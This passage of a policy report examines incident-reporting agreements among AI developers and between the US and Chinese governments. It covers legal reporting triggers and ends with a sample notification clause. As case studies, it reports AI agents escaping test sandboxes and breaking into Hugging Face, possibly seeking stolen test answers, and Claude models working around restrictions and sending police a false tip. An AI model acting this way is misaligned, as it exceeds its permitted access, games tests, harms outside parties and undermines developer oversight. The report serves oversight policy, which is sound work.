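OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought more standardised tools would help, and it saw a role for government testing institutes. Such an institute could also run a company's tests on a rival's unreleased model and report only the hazards it found, so neither company would need to see the other's model.

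### Sharing about model copying

Distillation is the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer some of its abilities. In early 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic separately disclosed evidence that Chinese laboratories were distilling their models on an industrial scale. The American companies seem to have good reason to cooperate. All three are victims, and each holds only part of the evidence, since a laboratory that one company blocks can turn to another.

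CNAS has identified information that would be useful to share, including account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour. Companies could also share hashed prompts, scrambled versions that let two companies check whether they received the same text without showing it to each other.

Even so, the Forum's members have done little together. Meserole testified that they "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and they had not discussed how to counter it.

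Just Security's article mainly blames antitrust fears, though it accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. Its writers had earlier drafted a legislative proposal to reduce those fears, and companies would benefit from a looser law, so both have a reason to stress this explanation. The legal worry is still plausible, because countering distillation could require competitors to agree on which customers to refuse or when to release a model.

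Companies can warn each other about a safety flaw without that kind of joint action. An incidents agreement would therefore be easier to defend if it covered only sharing information and left each company to decide its own response.

### Which parts of an incidents agreement are missing

The table compares two existing arrangements and one proposal with the four parts of an incidents agreement.

| Part | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI–Anthropic tests | SAFE draft |
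|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Limits on the use of shared information; no published rules for running tests safely | Terms of access to the models | Guidance that organisations could adopt |
| Direct channel | Through the Forum, among six companies | Between two companies for one exercise | Through an independently governed body |
| Notifications | Voluntary, with no event that requires a message | None | Confidential reports of incidents and near misses; timely notice to affected organisations |
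| Regular reviews | No published schedule | One round of tests | Structured reviews, with no fixed dates |

The industry has made the most progress on the channel. The most important thing still missing is a list of events that a company must warn its rivals about by a deadline. The industry also has no clear equivalent of INCSEA's annual reviews, so a company that suspects a rival of withholding a warning has no set occasion to ask about it.

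The gap may exist partly because of how the Forum divides up the subject. Its May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing and incident reporting from incident response, the urgent work of containing an event and recovering from it. In the brief, the developer leads the response, possibly with help from lawyers, technical consultants and government agencies, but the brief does not mention rival developers among the helpers. A warning under an incidents agreement is partly reporting and partly sharing, and may be as urgent as a response, so it fits none of the three categories well.

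The quickest way to fill the gap would be to amend the Forum's agreement, since its six members have already accepted terms on confidentiality and use. They could add a short list of reportable events, a deadline for the first message, contacts available at all hours and a fixed date for an annual review. SpaceXAI and smaller American companies could later sign the same terms without joining the Forum. Chinese developers probably could not, at least while the members regard some of them as attackers, so warnings to and from China would have to go through governments.

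## Setting up a channel between governments

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments have confirmed the agreement, but as of early December neither appears to have announced that the channel is open or explained how it will work.

### Slow progress from 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. White House and State Department officials led the US delegation, according to *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024). The Chinese delegation included the Foreign Ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and several agencies with technical responsibilities, such as the Ministry of Science and Technology.

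According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the meeting had no significant results, though the two sides identified some critical areas of risk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the delegations were mismatched, because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Watson's list shows that Chinese technical agencies also attended, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says they played a supporting role.

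Geopolitechs adds that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the United States saw them as a specialised discussion of national security and technology. Simply holding a meeting can help stabilise a relationship, but managing a technical risk requires some agreement on what to do next.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink reports that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because talks with Washington on the subject would set China apart from Russia. The statement set out a principle but no procedure. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

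Official talks became likely again in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to gov.cn. Semafor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose more narrowly, as setting best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Karson and Koh write that Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. They took much longer to begin. In early September, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

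### The September agreement and the Shenzhen meeting

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for eight hours. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. China confirmed that the two teams had discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

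Neither side cancelled the talks, although three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of distilling American models and China had dismissed the accusation, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports.

Both governments announced the channel on 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. China's version is one item in a list of eight, published in full in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). Under that item, the two sides would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The item contains no further detail about the channel.

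Two days later a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, whether China was changing its position. The reporter said China had favoured broad multilateral rules, but the new mechanism looked more like the limited American approach of safety talks and warnings between particular parties (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). Guo neither accepted nor rejected this description. He replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to communicate with the United States through the dialogue (Wu and Feng, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*, 2026).

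In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). The wider dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, EconoTimes reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the incident channel. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to draw up joint safety rules for AI, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent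 as saying they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

### What both governments have confirmed

Some of these claims come only from Washington. The table compares them with the Chinese statements of 26 September and 19 November.

| Subject | US officials | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
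| Purpose of the channel | Prompt warnings of serious incidents | Not specified |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | An aim of the talks | Not included |
| Joint safety rules | Agreed, according to Trump | Xi called for more communication and coordination |
| Military decisions that use AI | Humans must always be involved, according to Bessent | AI must remain under human control; no reference to military decisions |

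China may have agreed to some of these points in private, but a drafter should not rely on a commitment China has not acknowledged, since China could deny it without contradicting anything it has published. Trump's reference to joint rules is especially hard to interpret because he had rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He may have meant something much looser than rules.

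The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's September statement used "artificial intelligence", and its November account used "super intelligence" only when reporting what Trump had said. The choice of term could affect the channel's scope, because a chatbot that isn't superintelligent can still cause an international incident.

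Bessent spoke of the channel as unfinished in a speech on 10 November, which is probably the latest official description of it. Huxiu reported in September that the next round of the dialogue would take place in Shenzhen in November, but it is unclear whether it did. The channel is therefore best regarded as an agreed plan. In an emergency, officials would probably have to use their embassies or the older hotlines.

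### Which events, who answers and how fast

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. According to Huxiu, the governments disagreed most over this definition, and had not settled who decides that an event is a serious threat to national security or whether one side may set the threshold alone. China insists on reciprocity and does not want the United States to control the definition.

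The threshold for sending a message has to be fairly high. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British research organisation, of 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. But if each government sets its own threshold, either can stay silent about an event the other would find alarming. The two governments could instead agree on a short list of events that require a message, and give each other the right to ask about anything else.

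CNN reported the spring 2026 near miss with the Chinese cargo ship two days before Bessent made his proposal. Huxiu suggests that the incident led to the channel, though neither government has drawn that connection. Yet such an event probably would not trigger a message, because nobody was hurt and the United States would have had to admit an embarrassing mistake that China had not noticed.

It is also unclear who would answer. Bessent leads for the United States, but his department, the Treasury, does not train AI models or investigate their failures. Huxiu reported that China had not named an organisation to run its end of the line.

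Neither government has published a deadline for sending or acknowledging a message. The existing military line is a poor guide because a call on it normally requires 48 hours' notice. A deadline measured in hours would be short enough for a warning about stolen model weights that have not yet spread, but it may be too long if an AI system is already attacking power grids in several countries.

### Competing designs

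The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has published two related proposals that its researcher Karson Elmgren co-wrote. In the first, Elmgren and Koh recommend a channel for urgent, technical messages about AI incidents. It would be voluntary and would cover only risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Officials could not use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy.

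A three-tier framework would govern when and how officials use the channel. It draws on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The first tier would presumably carry routine exchanges, which Karson and Koh want so that staff at each end stay in practice. They also want both governments to formally recognise the channel and provide for its renewal.

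They count an event as an incident only if an AI system puts people or property in danger and the authorities must react quickly and on a large scale. Problems that develop slowly do not qualify. Neither would most near misses, so officials would share few lessons that might prevent the next emergency unless they did so during the routine exchanges.

The Institute's second proposal, from Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, could fill that gap. It is a standing dialogue modelled on the MMCA, the military maritime talks. The two governments would use it to develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review past incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, covering both military and non-military subjects.

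The MMCA is a surprising model, given that its talks stopped for more than two years and did little to change how pilots behaved. Godek and Elmgren read the precedents more favourably, arguing that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. A dialogue with this many subgroups might not stay narrow for long. Still, the naval model includes a reviewing body, which a hotline lacks.

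Ruhl prefers a hotline for both civilian and military AI. It could be a new line, or the two governments could agree to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. He also proposes an agreement modelled on the US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which stressed the importance of using the hotline to discuss accidents with nuclear weapons.

The existing lines have occasionally worked. Ruhl cites a war scare in 2020, when US officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly used the defence line to assure his counterpart that none was coming. A senior officer could say this with an authority that a civilian AI official would lack.

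This suggests dividing the work between defence and civilian channels. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the existing defence channels for military AI that operates in the physical world, such as drones and ships. The two militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) describes only an exchange of views at their working group's November meeting. In an AI-driven cyberattack, nobody may know at first whether a military is responsible, so neither channel is the obvious one to use. The people running the two channels would therefore need a way to pass messages to each other.

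Officials will need practice with whichever design they choose. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stresses regular contact before an emergency. Monthly test messages would be an easy way to start, and a missed reply would reveal a problem early.

### Choosing the host agencies

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead the American side of the channel, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The State Department already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has experience with urgent messages between governments. CAISI is the government's main contact with frontier developers and has agreements to test their models before release. Karson and Koh also suggest copying the nuclear centre's leadership structure, which pairs a State Department director with a military deputy. An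 AI centre could have a deputy from CAISI instead.

Karson and Koh suggest the Foreign Ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, for the Chinese end of the channel. The ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart but lacks technical expertise. The CAC assesses the security of models before release and is close to China's senior leaders. It is both a party body and a state agency, with a separate name for each role, and Karson and Koh want it to take part as the state agency.

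Alternatively, the CAC could lead, which would connect the line directly to technical experts and could save a good deal of time. Under the joint arrangement, a warning might go from an American developer to CAISI, then to the State Department, the Foreign Ministry, the CAC and finally a Chinese developer. If each of the five handovers took two hours (an invented figure), the warning would arrive after ten hours. If CAISI could write directly to the CAC, the warning would need only three handovers and arrive after six hours. The diplomats could receive a copy at the same time.

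Karson and Koh think the CAC could pass messages to technical staff without first sending them to political superiors. This may be optimistic, because the Communist Party has kept political control over military communication with the United States and could easily control a civilian line too. The agreement could at least let staff acknowledge a message and answer simple technical questions without asking permission first.

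The actual negotiators do not match these suggestions. Bessent and He handle economic relations and discussed AI alongside trade. Their involvement gives the idea support from people close to both presidents, but it could also tie the channel to disputes over tariffs and chips, which is a good reason to move its daily operation elsewhere.

### Objections to the channel

**China may demand concessions.** Karson and Koh acknowledge that China has done this with earlier bilateral mechanisms. They reply that neither government can easily use the channel as leverage if both feel they need it. They see signs of this need in Washington, where Anthropic's Mythos model appears to have prompted closer government oversight of frontier AI. In China, Xi has spoken of the danger of losing control of technology, and the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

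The September agreement supports their reply to some extent, because China accepted the channel even though chip export controls were not on the agenda. But at the same summit the two governments also extended a trade truce and confirmed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, so outsiders cannot tell what China received in return for the channel. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute remained unresolved after Shenzhen. China could still raise it as a condition for making the channel work.

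Chinese analysts mostly present the idea as serving China's interests. Teng, an analyst quoted in China Daily, would limit cooperation to areas of shared risk, such as crisis communication and attacks by non-state actors. He calls this "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession. Ruhl reports that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has pointed to INCSEA as a successful model. Many of these analysts work for state institutions or speak through state media, so their support suggests that the authorities find the idea acceptable. It is weaker evidence of how China would act in a crisis.

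**A message may reveal intelligence, or the other side may not believe it.** If the United States learned by spying of a dangerous event in a Chinese laboratory, warning China could expose the source. Karson and Koh's ban on exchanging intelligence would avoid this, but it would also keep some important warnings out of the channel. The ban would matter less if each government mainly reported incidents involving its own country's systems.

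Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that each side could easily mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for deliberate escalation. A message saying that the attack was an accident would help only if the recipient believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack might send the same message. The sender can make its message more credible by including facts that the recipient can check. For example, the sender might list the network addresses the AI system is using, describe how to block it and say when the developer will shut it down. If the attack then stops when the sender said it would, the explanation becomes more plausible.

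**Governments may not know about incidents at their own companies.** Karson and Koh accept that incident reporting within both countries is underdeveloped. They would start building the channel anyway, because it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. Their argument seems right for emergencies, when a company is likely to ask its government for help, but it is less convincing for near misses, which a company can keep to itself.

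An uninformed answer could also do harm. Suppose Beijing asks whether an American model is behind an attack, and Washington says no because the developer has not told anyone. If the truth comes out a week later, Chinese officials may conclude that Washington lied. Staff should therefore be free to say that they do not know yet, and CAISI and the CAC should be able to demand a quick search of a developer's records.

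Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. If one of those models is attacking foreign systems, the developer and the Chinese government may not know who is running it. Brookings lists the approach to open models among the issues the two governments still have to address.

**Either side may suspend the channel during a political dispute.** Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because such disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. But China has suspended civilian contacts too. When it suspended military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, it also suspended climate talks and cooperation against drugs. If Beijing still regards the AI dialogue as similar to the climate talks, as Geopolitechs suggests it did in 2024, it might suspend the AI dialogue for the same reasons.

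Some signs suggest that both governments want contacts to last longer this time. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News. The channel has not yet faced a serious test.

Drafters can reduce the damage from a suspension by separating the emergency line from the dialogue, so that cancelling a meeting does not close the line. The text could also state that both governments will keep answering urgent messages while other talks are suspended. A government determined to stay silent could still ignore both provisions, so it would be prudent to keep another route open, such as the international reporting pilot that Singapore has proposed.

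## Deciding what must be reported

Every channel needs a trigger, meaning a definition of the events that a party must report. If the trigger is vague, a developer can decide that an event does not qualify, and often nobody else will know enough to disagree.

### Choices in drawing the trigger

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines nine safety-critical industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares reporting systems on seven dimensions: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

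A drafter should settle the goal first, because it affects most of the other choices. A reporting system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them. Few systems do both, since companies that expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer information. An agreement between rivals is meant for learning, so it can cover more events than a law backed by penalties, as long as a report does not count against the company that sends it.

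An agreement could require developers to report only events that caused harm, or near misses as well. Most of the evidence comes from near misses. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while 82% caused none. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote a 2023 survey of experts in which 96% of 51 respondents agreed that leading AI laboratories should report accidents and near misses to government bodies and to each other. Three years later, the Frontier Model Forum's members still have no duty to do so, which suggests that the terms are harder to agree on than the principle.

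Severity is harder to define. A threshold in deaths or dollars is clear, but any event that crosses it will probably be in the news before a rival receives the notice. Arnold and Llerena would instead have companies report the information most likely to change people's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. This is closer to what rivals need, but a company would have to guess what others already know. A list of observable events would be easier to apply.

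The trigger must also cover internal tests. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during a test, so the bill would not have required OpenAI to report it. Tests may be riskier than public use in some ways, because developers run them with fewer safeguards. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the breach that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

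Finally, the trigger could include dangerous findings as well as events. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that, before releasing a model, a company write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. For example, if the company had claimed that its model could not help an amateur find software flaws, it would have to report a test showing otherwise, even if nobody had misused the model.

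This definition adapts to each new model, and it covers near misses without a separate rule. But a company that makes vague claims would have little to report, and rivals could not tell whether a claim had weakened unless they could read the argument for it. An agreement could avoid both problems by listing a few claims that every party makes, such as that its test environments are sealed.

### Too wide or too narrow

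Wei and Heim cite healthcare estimates as high as 300 near misses for each harmful event. If AI had the same ratio, a developer with ten harmful events a year could have 3,000 near misses, too many for rivals to read a separate notice about each one. A broad reporting requirement may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment creates a duty to report, but no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to do it badly or not at all.

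Companies can more easily evade reporting rules with narrow or vague triggers. US rules were once unclear about which documents on safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later issued a recall for exactly the problem the regulator had identified. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

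A sensible compromise is to require short initial reports on a wide range of events. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for statutes, with broad categories for light reports and narrower ones for more burdensome disclosures.

### What the laws require

California's law is already in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

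- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

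The first category would not require a developer to report the theft of its model's weights unless someone was hurt, even if a foreign intelligence service stole the most capable model in the world. Rivals would want to know about such a theft at once, because the thieves might try the same method on them.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories but sets a shorter deadline. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new state office that will receive the reports can also write rules requiring more information after an incident.

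The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. In draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) notes that the Act does not define a plain "incident" or require anyone to report one. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the details for these developers, who may follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act.

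Under the code, a company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. A breach or a power failure probably has a shorter deadline than a death because it can spread while officials wait, and an early report may limit the damage. A drafter could likewise set each deadline according to how much others can still do to limit the harm.

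| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From 1 January 2027 | Enforcement of the Act's rules due from 2 August 2026 |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Not covered as theft | Not covered as theft | Covered as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Near misses | Only through the deception category | Only through the deception category | Only as background in a report on a serious incident |
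| First report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a finding or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

When each deadline starts matters almost as much as its length. New York's 72 hours begin once a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the company cannot delay the report by prolonging its investigation. The EU code similarly applies when a company has good reason to suspect that its model helped cause an incident. The company is then expected to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

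### Whether a regulator could pass warnings on

Under all three sets of rules, reports go to governments. California may forward them to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. New York may forward them to other government bodies. Neither statute expressly allows the state to send a report to another developer. Both exempt the reports from public records laws, so a rival could not obtain one through a records request.

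Each state will also publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A developer might learn from these reports that a certain kind of failure is becoming more common, but it would learn too late to prevent the same failure in its own laboratory, and the reports may leave out the technical details it would need.

A federal agency could be a better route, since California can forward reports to the federal government, which already works with frontier developers. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies directly. They also note that the EU can share information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. But each extra step takes time. California's law lets a developer wait 15 days before reporting, and the agency would then have to review the report, remove trade secrets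 and decide whom to warn.

Fear of penalties also discourages reporting through a regulator. The US aviation regulator gave its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so a neutral host is not enough if companies see little benefit in taking part. The most reliable arrangement for urgent warnings is probably for developers to notify each other and the government at the same time.

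### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI knew something was wrong before its models broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, heavy activity by AI agents made one of its internal software services unavailable on 4 July. By 8 July the company had rebuilt the service, withdrawn the agents' credentials and told the software's supplier, JFrog, about a security flaw. The agents regained unintended internet access the same day, and by 10 July one of them had obtained credentials for Hugging Face.

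The supplier therefore received a warning within days, as is normal for software flaws, but other AI developers apparently had to wait for the public announcements of 16 and 21 July. The first, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

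OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together once the breach was public. Axios reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's detailed account of the breach. Even that account later needed corrections about the length of the attack and the role of third parties, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A company that must be certain before it reports may therefore give its first notice weeks late.

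Whether the law required a report depends on the jurisdiction. In California, only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass a test with stolen answers, although it is unclear whether they hid what they were doing. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill rather than to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A company might need a full investigation to decide whether these conditions hold, even though the report is meant to reveal such facts.

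New York's law was not yet in force and would have raised the same doubts. The EU code fits the breach much better because it explicitly includes cyberattacks. Its five-day reporting period would have started when OpenAI learned that its models were involved. That was no later than 21 July, so a report was due by 26 July at the latest. OpenAI told the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September brief. The Commission could not yet have punished a failure to report, because enforcement was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

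Rivals would have gained from an earlier warning. Anthropic found its own three break-ins within about a day of starting to look, and a short notice from OpenAI on 8 July would have let it start around two weeks sooner. The notice probably would not have protected Hugging Face, since OpenAI had no obvious reason then to think Hugging Face was a target. OpenAI's engineers may also have seen only an overloaded service and a software flaw, and not yet realised that the agents had escaped. A trigger should therefore describe what happened, so that staff can apply it before they understand why it happened.

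### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

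In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

No law discussed here clearly required Anthropic to report the false tip. Nobody was hurt, the model did not obviously deceive Anthropic, and a single piece of spam does not suggest a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU code would probably not apply either, because the tip caused no serious harm and submitting a form to a public website is not a serious cybersecurity breach. The same is probably true of most of the other actions in the report, given their minimal impact.

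The police had the strongest claim to an early warning, since a false lead could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. An agreement between rivals would have helped them only if it also required developers to tell the people affected. Rivals would probably still have benefited, though less than in July. A developer that lets its models use live websites during tests would want to know that a competitor's models had misused such access and that the competitor had decided to withdraw it.

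The two-month delay also shows the limits of a reporting deadline. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an event does not make it discover the event sooner, and can even reward poor monitoring. Starting the deadline at the event would be unfair, because a company cannot report what it does not know. A better solution is for each notice to give the dates of both the event and its discovery. Rivals could then see which companies are slow to find problems and raise the delays at the regular review.

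### A sample trigger clause

The following clause is for an agreement between companies. What each notice should contain is a separate question.

> **Level 1.** A party must notify every other party directly within 24 hours if it has reason to believe that:
> (a) its AI system is acting on outside systems without authorisation, and the party cannot confirm that it has stopped;
> (b) an unauthorised person or AI system has obtained the weights of a frontier model; or
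> (c) an AI system poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
>
> **Level 2.** A party must report within 72 hours, directly or through the intermediary, if it has reason to believe that:
> (a) an AI system left an environment meant to isolate it, or entered an outside organisation's non-public systems, and has since stopped;
> (b) an AI system disabled, evaded or falsified its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this; or
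> (c) a safeguard against catastrophic misuse has failed in a way that probably affects other parties' models.
>
> **Level 3.** A party must report within 30 days, through the intermediary, individually or in summary, if it has learned of:
> (a) any other unauthorised action by its AI system on an outside system;
> (b) an event that would have reached Level 1 or 2 if one more safeguard had failed; or
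> (c) a new hazardous capability in one of its models.
>
> These duties cover tests, internal use and public products. Each deadline runs from the first reasonable suspicion, even if the cause is unknown. Each notice must give the dates of the event and of its discovery. A notice is not an admission of fault.

The last sentence has a precedent in the European Commission's position on reports under the AI Act, as described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. A private agreement would bind only its parties, so a victim could still sue.

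The table applies the clause to the 2026 cases.

| Event | Level | Notice due | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents misuse an internal service | 2 | 11 July, if OpenAI suspected an escape by 8 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 1, or 2 once OpenAI had stopped them | 24 or 72 hours after OpenAI suspected its models | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
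| An OpenAI model escapes a sandbox and posts to GitHub | 2 | 72 hours after OpenAI suspected it | 20 July |
| Anthropic finds three earlier break-ins | 2 | 72 hours after Anthropic suspected each one | From Anthropic's public report |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip | 3 | 30 days after Anthropic learned of it | 9 October |

The clause would have made the most difference in the first row, where rivals could have been warned ten days before OpenAI's announcement. In the Hugging Face row, it might have given them little extra warning, depending on how soon OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Under Level 3, rivals would have learned of the false tip earlier only if Anthropic had found it sooner or taken more than 30 days to disclose it.

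Level 2 should produce a manageable number of notices. Anthropic's July review found about one break-in per 47,000 test runs. At that rate, six companies that each ran a million such tests a year (an invented figure) would together send about 128 notices, or two or three a week. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's three cases all stemmed from a single configuration error, and other companies may have better or worse controls. Level 3 allows summaries because near misses could be far more numerous.

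Companies are most likely to resist or ignore Level 3(c), on hazardous capabilities, because it could reveal a lead over their rivals. The 30 days and the intermediary reduce that risk but do not remove it. If companies refuse to sign with this item included, the drafter could make it voluntary and keep the rest. Level 2(c) would still cover findings that a shared safeguard has failed, which reveal less about the sender's progress and are more immediately useful to the recipient.

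Governments would need a shorter clause. Xiao writes that the United States and China should be able to communicate about major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant cyber events involving AI, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Unexpected behaviour is too broad a category for an emergency line. The two governments could limit that line to Level 1 events that might affect the other country and discuss the rest in their regular dialogue.

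## Writing a warning that keeps trade secrets

A trigger determines when a developer must send a notice, but the developer's managers will worry more about what the notice reveals. For most incidents, they can protect trade secrets by leaving them out, because most of the facts a rival needs for its own safety wouldn't help it compete. This is harder to do when the hazard is itself a trade secret.

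### What a rival needs in order to act

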